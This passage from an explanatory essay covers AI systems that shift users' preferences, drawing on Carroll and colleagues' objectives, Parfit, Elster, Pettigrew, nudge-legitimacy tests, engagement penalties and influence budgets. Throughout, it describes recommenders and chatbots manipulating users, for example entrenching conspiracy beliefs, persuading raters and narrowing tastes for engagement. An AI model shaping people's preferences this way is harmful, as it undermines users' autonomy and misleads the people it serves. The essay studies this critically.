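| The person at the start (initial) | If Bob starts out converted, it keeps him that way |
| The person they would have become without the system | It can't help anyone grow beyond that, and it may still serve clickbait |
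| The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how preferences evolve | Often the only policy left is to do nothing |
| The person now, for the next step only | It serves clickbait |
| One chosen version of the person | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Every version, each with a veto | Often the only policy left is to do nothing |

Serving initial preferences doesn't remove the incentive to change people. Suppose Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would hate the life. Judged by his initial preferences, the best policy is still to make him a poet and keep encouraging him, which would turn him into someone who wants only to stop.

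Existing methods loosely resemble some of these objectives. A recommender trained to maximise clicks over a long period serves current preferences. RLHF for chatbots is close to serving final preferences, because raters judge a response after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. A company that learns a user's preferences once and then trains a system on them serves initial preferences.

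### Lock-in

A system that serves a user's initial preferences can cause lock-in by keeping those preferences from changing. If it starts serving Bob after his conversion, it will show him conspiracy theories every day. If he happens to lose interest, it will try to revive that interest, whether or not he wants it to. In a more realistic example from Carroll and colleagues, a therapy chatbot learns Charlie's values while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It keeps encouraging those patterns, which he might otherwise have come to question.

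Asking again every month and retraining doesn't help if the system has kept the person as they were, because they will sincerely repeat their old answer. Suppose that converted Bob, left to himself, would have a 5% chance of losing interest each month, and that the system's daily supply reduces this to 0.5%. After a year, the chance that he has stayed a believer throughout is 94% with the system and 54% without it. The company would then have twelve honest monthly interviews that nearly always agree.

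Asking users again works well when their tastes change for reasons outside the system, such as a new job, but fails when the system itself keeps their tastes from changing. A better safeguard is for the system to keep offering items it predicts the user won't like, as duelling bandit algorithms do, and to accept some lower scores as a result.

### When every self has a veto

The last objective in the table, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"), is the most cautious. A policy is acceptable only if every version of themselves that the person could become scores it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the acceptable policies, the system picks one for which any alternative that one version scores higher is scored lower by another version.

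The rule works well for Taylor, who can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The Taylor who becomes a cook and the Taylor who becomes a teacher would disagree about which career is better, but both would agree with the undecided Taylor that staying undecided is worst. The rule therefore allows the assistant to encourage either career.

A single conspiracy theory leaves ordinary Bob 110 points worse off than doing nothing, so he vetoes it. Tired Diana vetoes the nudge for the same reason. Doing nothing always passes, because the rule compares it only with itself. Converted Bob scores doing nothing at −100 a step, but he never gets a vote on it.

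The more ways a system could change someone, the more versions of that person could also veto its actions. Many vetoes may be appropriate for a system that can turn people into conspiracy theorists, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all. But many vetoes are a poor result for a tutor, whose job is to change a student's interests. Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that the rule would probably often recommend inaction in real situations, and that it needs an account of which changes are good.

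### Past desires, sour grapes and future selves

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit asked whether a desire you have lost still gives you a reason to act. In his example, when you were young you wanted above all to be a poet, and not just for as long as the desire lasted. Now the desire is gone, and most people think they would have no reason to start writing poems. Yet many of them also think it irrational to ignore desires they will have later, such as wanting a decent pension.

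Parfit argued that this combination is unstable. If the timing of a desire makes no difference, past desires should count alongside future ones. If timing does matter, someone could reasonably care only about what they want now. You have a reason to disregard the old desire if you lost it because you changed your mind about the value of poetry, but that doesn't solve the problem when a desire simply fades.

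Parfit points out that some desires are conditional on their own persistence, like wanting to swim this evening if you still feel like it by then. The reader's wish for 100-word items was surely of this kind, so it stops counting once the reader no longer has it. Alice, however, gave her instruction because she expected to want something else later, so it has some authority over her later wishes, though perhaps not forever.

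In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster wrote about people who come to want only what they can get. In the fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If welfare means having one's desires satisfied, the fox has lost nothing, which seems wrong if he doesn't want the grapes only because they are out of reach. Elster called these preferences adaptive. They form without the person's awareness, unlike preferences that come from a deliberate effort to change one's own character. One check is to put the grapes within reach and see whether the fox still turns them down.

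Adapting one's preferences to what is possible is not always a loss. An injured footballer may take up chess and come to love it, and it would be odd to call that love a mistake. Donald Bruckner defended many adaptive preferences along these lines in 2009, provided that the person endorses them.

Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes that a person should decide by a weighted average of what their different selves value. Apply this to Bob, with a weight of w on the converted Bob and 1 − w on the ordinary one. Three steps of influence are worth

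−300 × (1 − w) + 300 × w = 600 × w − 300

If the system does nothing, only ordinary Bob exists, and the value is 30. Influencing him is then better when w is above 0.55, so if Bob weighs both selves equally, the system should leave him alone.

This gives a definite answer where the other objectives give conflicting ones, but the answer depends entirely on the weights. Carroll and colleagues point out that it's unclear how to choose them, and that plans may become inconsistent if the person chooses them again at each decision. For example, ordinary Bob might set w at 0.4, but if someone converts him anyway, the new Bob might set it at 0.9 and refuse to go back.

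### Whether a change was legitimate

Most people would give converted Bob less say because of how he came to exist, but a weighted average doesn't account for that unless the weights reflect it. Writers on nudging have proposed tests that could account for it. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein suggested in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if the people it affects judge themselves better off afterwards. Pettigrew replied in 2022 that a manipulative nudge could pass this test by changing how people judge it, and proposed that they should approve of the nudge both before and after. ParetoUD extends that idea to long sequences of actions. A third possibility, which John Christman developed in his work on autonomy, is to ask whether the person would still accept the preference after learning how they came to have it.

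These tests give different results in two cases from studies of asking. The first is the participant in the kidney study who ends up deciding only by life years gained, assuming that this came from thinking it over and not from tiredness. Keswani and colleagues argue that in that case an AI system should follow the later, better-formed view. The view passes the test of judgement afterwards, because the participant accepts it. It may well fail Pettigrew's test, because the participant began by weighing many facts and might have rejected a system that considered only one. It passes the third test, because learning that the view came from comparing hundreds of cases gives the participant no reason to drop it.

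The second case is a participant in Thomas Strandberg's experiments who defended a secretly altered political answer, and whose attitude remained shifted toward it a week later. They would probably endorse the attitude if asked, so it passes the first test. It fails Pettigrew's, because they had originally said something else. On the third, they might well abandon the new attitude after learning about the trick. But they might also decide that the arguments they invented were good, and then it would be hard to deny that the attitude is really theirs.

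The disclosure test fits these cases best of the three. It allows people to learn, which requiring prior agreement can prevent, and it at least gives a steered person a chance to object. Its weakness is that people are unreliable at reporting how their own preferences changed. The participant in the kidney study may not know whether they were thinking or tired, so anyone applying the test needs a record of what happened as well as the person's own account.

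A change in preferences is easier to defend when it comes from correcting a mistaken belief. Kanwal and Tran cite earlier research in which students' preferences about their education partly depended on inaccurate folk theories, and changed once somebody corrected them. They propose that a system should at least not increase the factual errors behind a person's preferences. That would rule out most of what the system does to Bob, but it doesn't help with preferences about the length of news items, where there is no fact to get wrong.

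### Penalties for moving people

If nobody can settle which changes are good, a designer might at least limit how much change a system causes. The 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues does this with a penalty. First, the researchers train a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it can predict how their preferences would develop under a new recommender. They then train the recommender on a sum of three scores for each item the user picks:

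- how much the user values it with their present preferences
- how much they would have valued it with their initial preferences
- how much they would have valued it with the preferences they would have developed under a recommender that shows random items

The second and third scores represent "safe shifts", preference changes the designers are willing to trust. A recommender that pushes users toward new preferences can score well on the first but will score badly on the other two.

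The researchers tested this on simulated users. These are the totals when they trained and evaluated recommenders with full knowledge of how the users' preferences worked:

| Score by | One step ahead, no penalty | Long-term, no penalty | Long-term, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random items | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

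The unpenalised long-term recommender pushed users into one small region of possible tastes and got the most engagement. Its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by users' original preferences. The penalty fixed that but reduced engagement by about 30%, enough to matter to a company. The recommender that looked only one step ahead shifted users' tastes in the same direction, but less.

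A recommender trained on all three scores should do well on them, so the harder question is whether the method works when designers have to estimate users' preferences. When the researchers replaced full knowledge of those preferences with their learned model, it still ranked the penalised recommender first. But the model was most misleading about the unpenalised recommender, which designers would most need a warning about. It put that recommender's total score at 7.17, when the true total was 3.36.

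The researchers also designed the simulation to reward changing users' preferences. Simulated users chose more predictably in some regions of taste than in others, so the third premise was true by design. The researchers acknowledge that it may not be true in real settings.

### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran set a limit instead of a penalty. Their measure of influence at time t is the distance between the preferences expected under the system and those expected under some baseline:

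Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ with the system], E[θₜ with the baseline])

Here E is the expected value and d is any distance measure that suits how the designer represents preferences. A policy is acceptable only if the sum of Δ(t) over the whole period stays within a budget B and Δ(t) never exceeds a cap δ.

Suppose the reader whose ideal length crept from 100 words towards 125 would otherwise have stayed at 100. The distances are 10 words in the first round, 16 in the second and about 20 in the third, levelling off at 25. After ten rounds they add up to 213, so a budget of 200 would run out in round ten, when the reader has almost stopped changing. Because the measure counts the same shift again in every round, any lasting change would eventually exhaust any budget.

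The cap also fails to limit the speed of change, which is what Kanwal and Tran intend it to do. Δ(t) is the distance from the baseline, not the distance moved since the previous step, so a cap of 25 words would allow a jump of 25 words overnight and forbid a drift of 30 words over ten years. Limiting speed would require comparing each step with the one before.

Using expected values can also miss influence. If a system is equally likely to raise or lower a reader's preferred length by 20 words, the expected preference doesn't change, so Δ is zero. Comparing the full range of likely outcomes would solve this. Designers could repair these faults, since Kanwal and Tran call their framework a sketch, with no experiments and no proposed values for B or δ.

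A more lasting contribution is that they separate what the algorithm does from how designers arrange the interaction, including how the system asks users for their preferences. Penalising the algorithm won't help if the influence comes from how a product team worded a weekly question.

### Memories that users can inspect and edit

Another approach is to let users see and change the system's assumptions about them, as Meta partly does with Muse. Respondents in *Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were mildly positive about such control, both setting preferences in advance and correcting results afterwards, though they differed on how much it mattered. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence users, often because they wanted to decide for themselves.

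Letting users edit the system's notes about their preferences works well for correcting wrong notes. For example, a reader who finds "Prefers short items" can add "on weekdays". Editing does little about preference changes that the system caused, because a reader who now likes 125-word items will find a note recording that length correct. Showing readers a note also in effect asks them whether it is right, and seeing the system's guess can influence their answer.

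A system's memory of a user's preferences would be more useful if it also recorded how they had changed. The system could then tell the user, "In March you asked for items of about 100 words. Since then we have mostly sent longer ones, and you now choose 125," which is the information the test of disclosure requires. The user might not mind, or might ask for a fortnight of short items to see whether they still like them, which is Elster's check with the grapes. This is easy to do and lets the user decide, but it covers only what the system has written down, not what training has put into the model's weights.

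### The missing baseline

Penalties and budgets both compare a person with how they would have been without the system, which nobody can observe. The assistant has already sent the reader long items, so there is no record of what the reader would have been like without them.

Comparing randomised groups can show the assistant's average effect on readers' preferences. Suppose that readers with the assistant went from preferring 100 words to preferring 125, while similar readers without it went from 100 to 115 over the same months. The assistant's average effect is then 10 words. That average may be enough for setting a limit on a system, because the company is choosing a policy for everybody. But individuals can't use it to work out whether their taste is their own doing, because any one reader might have reached 125 without the assistant or dropped to 90.

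Designers also have to decide what "without the system" means. The 2022 paper uses random items as a stand-in for someone who could see everything on offer and choose freely. Studies of social media more often use a chronological feed, and some use no platform at all. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor may be the right comparison for an educational system. These choices can reverse the result. Suppose the reader now wants 125 words, but would have wanted 100 with no digest, 110 with items of random length and 140 with a good newspaper. Depending on the comparison, the assistant has raised their preferred length by 25 words, raised it by 15 or held it back by 15.

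A learned model can estimate how one person's preferences would have developed without the system, but designers can check its predictions only against observed behaviour. Pausing the system for a while is more direct, though the trial on X suggests that some effects persist after people switch an algorithm off.

Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction is hard to define in practice, and argue that designers should be more cautious about influence where inaction is hardest to define. This advice is sensible for a new product, because the company can still withhold it from some people from the start. It is much harder to follow for an assistant that hundreds of millions of people already use, because people who have never used it may differ from those who have in ways that also affect their preferences.
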